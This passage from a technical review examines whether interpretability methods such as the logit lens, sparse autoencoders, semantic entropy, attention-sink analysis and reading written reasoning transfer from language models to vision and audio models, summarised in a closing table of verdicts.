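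Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that there is a deeper obstacle. They challenge the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that good enough models of text and images converge on equivalent representations. The ICLR abstract *Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities* makes the same case and states that no linear transformation can align text and image representations.

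The argument rests on a fact of linear algebra. Let tᵢ be the text vector for concept i and vᵢ its image vector. A linear map that sends every tᵢ to vᵢ exists exactly when, for all numbers aᵢ,

Σ aᵢtᵢ = 0 implies Σ aᵢvᵢ = 0

For analyses that add and subtract concepts to transfer from text to images, a sum that holds in text, such as "horse" plus "stripes" equals "zebra", must also hold for images. Gideoni and colleagues tested 15,455 analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", by checking whether queen − king + man is close to woman. The right concept was among the ten nearest to the result more than 75% of the time for every text model and less than 45% of the time for every vision model.

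This doesn't quite prove that no linear map exists. The theorem concerns exact sums, but the analogies hold only approximately, even in text. The test covers 746 concepts, and many text models represent each concept with 768 numbers. In a space that large, 746 vectors can be linearly independent, in which case a linear map always exists for those concepts, though it could be useless for any others.

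The researchers also compared how similar pairs of pictures are with how similar their captions are. Two pictures of small birds on branches had a similarity of −0.06, while their captions had a similarity of 0.97. The typical gap between image and text similarities was 3.3 times the gap between two text models. However, the two text models were closely related, and the gap between two vision encoders from different families, DINOv3 and CLIP, was 10.9 times the text-model gap. The measure therefore reflects differences in how models are trained as well as differences between pictures and words.

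### A model that has never seen "pizza" with a picture

Gideoni and colleagues got their most direct evidence by training a version of LLaVA-1.5 whose image encoder had been trained only to classify photographs. They removed all examples of certain concepts, such as pizza and umbrella, from the data used to connect images with text. The encoder could recognise these objects, and the language model had learned the words for them.

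| Model | Concepts left out | Full training data |
|---|---|---|
| Small model matching images and text | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Small captioning model | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 21.5% | 87.3% |

The figures show how often each model identified the concepts in new pictures. The larger model described a pizza as a large, round pie with a crust. This counts as a failure because the answer has to contain the word "pizza", but the model clearly received some visual information. The 21.5% rate also shows some limited generalisation, since a model that writes freely would rarely name the right object by chance.

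Gideoni and colleagues also trained 37 LLaVA models with different image encoders. Models whose encoder and language model represented concepts more similarly tended to do better on four tests of simple visual failures, including MMVP and BlindTest. The correlation was close to zero on two tests of reasoning. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that making the representations more similar removes the failures.

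Krojer and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Most image tokens were interpretable even when the encoder was DINOv2, which never trained on text, and a linear connector worked about as well as a more complex one. But they had trained each connector on detailed captions, so it could learn to connect common objects with words. Their test doesn't show that image and text representations matched before this training, or that a connector would work for an object missing from the captions.

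Partial convergence fits both sets of results, and Gideoni and colleagues consider it likely. A direction for "dog" found in text may therefore work on image tokens, because dogs are common in captions. That assumption is riskier for a particular shade of green or a rare object. Before using a text direction to diagnose a failure, a researcher should check that the activation along it changes when the relevant part of the picture changes. Adding the direction to the encoder's states requires a map between the two spaces.

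### Disagreement among repeated answers

Semantic entropy treats disagreement as a warning sign. A program asks a model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and groups answers that mean the same thing. If p(C) is the share of answers in group C, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p(C) log p(C)

Suppose a model counts the people in a photograph ten times and answers "two" seven times and "three" three times. The entropy of its answers is −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.3 log 0.3) = 0.61, using natural logarithms. Ten identical answers would have zero entropy. The method assumes that a model's answers will vary when it lacks the necessary information.

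The formula works on any answers written in words, but it can't show whether the uncertainty comes from the picture or the question. *HEDGE* (2025) describes a method called VASE, which compares the entropy for a clean picture with the entropy for an altered one, and combines this method with other measures of disagreement.

The assumption fails when a model gives the usual answer every time. If a model counts four legs on a five-legged puma in all ten attempts, its answers have zero semantic entropy. If it also answers "four" for the altered picture, comparing the two sets of answers doesn't reveal the error. By contrast, Gemini 3 Pro gave many different diagnoses when repeatedly asked about missing medical images, so semantic entropy might have flagged those answers.

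*Careless Whisper* uses a rough equivalent for speech recognition, comparing two transcripts of each clip. This likewise misses inventions that appear in both transcripts. It also needs some randomness, because a recogniser that always picks the most likely token normally produces the same transcript each time.

Generating repeated answers takes a lot of compute. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) used a statistical estimate to cut the number needed on text by 41% on average. *SEReDeEP* (2025) describes probes that predict semantic entropy from a model's internal states and lose only about 10% of the precision. Neither result covers images or sound.

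### Attention parked on the background

In a transformer, each attention head takes a weighted average of information from other tokens, and the weights must add up to one. Even when no token is relevant, the weight has to go somewhere. In language models it often goes to the first token, which is then called an attention sink. If the sink has 95% of the weight and contributes a vector close to zero, the head adds almost nothing.

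Vision transformers do something similar with patches of background. In 2023, Timothée Darcet and colleagues found patches with unusually long vectors (high norms) in uninformative parts of images. They proposed adding empty tokens, called registers, for the network to use instead. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) links these patches to the sinks in language models and removes their high norms without retraining, by editing the neurons that produce them. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) notes that the patches tend to lie near the edges of an image and attract attention whatever the image shows.

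Researchers therefore need to be careful with attention maps. If a boat classifier's attention falls on a patch of water, the patch may be a shortcut or it may be a sink. Blocking attention to the patch doesn't always show which it is. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) found that some sinks in vision transformers are idle, and setting their contribution to zero changes little. But removing attention to an idle sink disrupts the network, because the attention weight has to go to other patches. Other sinks broadcast the same information to many patches, and setting their contribution to zero changes the results substantially. Registers take over both roles, so they move the sinks out of the image patches without eliminating them.

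The method for finding sinks also affects the result. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) defines outliers as the 2% of tokens with the longest vectors in each model. Every model has a longest 2%, so this rule can't show by itself that a model has sinks. A large gap between the outliers and the average is better evidence. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), engineers found that a household robot's attention stayed on a few fixed image positions. The encoder's vector for one position had a length of 313, compared with an average of 22. They added registers and other places for unused attention, and after 60,000 training steps the attention followed a bag of popcorn the robot was reaching for. The new registers had barely changed early in training, so adding them to an existing model may not work immediately.

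Attention sinks may also affect studies of audio models. When a speech recogniser gives most of its attention to text, part of that attention could be on a sink and be weak evidence of which words influenced the output.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Using this reasoning to diagnose a failure assumes that the steps influence the answer. When the input includes a picture, the steps also have to describe it accurately. Steps may influence the answer but misdescribe the picture, as when a model reasons consistently from a detail it invented.

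The language model in a multimodal system writes the reasoning, so researchers could study that reasoning with the same experiments they use for text. But fluent visual reasoning is not evidence that a model used the image, because models also describe images nobody supplied. Mirage Probes found only correlational signs of this in models' internal states. The small gain on ActiveVision suggests that more reasoning does not reliably correct the failures, and the ICLR abstract reports that reasoning does not remove the failures it examined.

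A model's written reasoning can still suggest what to test. In the falling light-bulb example, one of Claude Opus 5's written steps was to reject the possibility that the bulb was behind the man. To test whether that step affects the answer, a researcher could edit it to place the bulb behind him and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the step probably didn't determine it. To test whether the image still affects the answer directly, the researcher could move the bulb in the picture and keep the written steps fixed.

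### Which analyses transfer

In the table, "untested" means that none of the studies above tested the analysis on that part of a system.

| Analysis and where it is used | Assumption | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens on image tokens in a language model | Earlier layers use the output layer's format | 24% of tokens interpretable; 68% when compared with words in context | Transfers with changes |
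| Logit lens on a pure vision encoder | The network has an output vocabulary | DINOv2 has none | Fails |
| Sparse autoencoders on vision and audio encoders | States are sums of a few meaningful features | Useful for repairing Whisper, but features can be unstable and common quality measures unreliable | Transfers with changes |
| Text features and directions on image tokens in a language model | Pictures and words shift the states in the same way | Matches tripled after extra training; one model family did not align without it | Transfers with changes |
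| Text directions added directly to an image encoder | Both use the same space | The spaces differ, and maps between them generalise poorly to new concepts | Fails |
| Semantic entropy on answers about images | Wrong answers vary | Versions for images exist, but repeated usual answers escape detection | Transfers with changes |
| Semantic entropy on speech transcripts | Invented text varies | Comparing two transcripts found some inventions; nobody calculated the entropy | Untested |
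| Attention sinks in vision transformers | Heads need somewhere to put unused weight | Sinks occur on background patches and move to registers | Transfers with changes |
| Attention sinks in audio encoders | The same | No direct test | Untested |
| Written reasoning about images or sound | The written steps influence the answer | Models reason about absent images; no test of whether the steps determine the answer | Untested |
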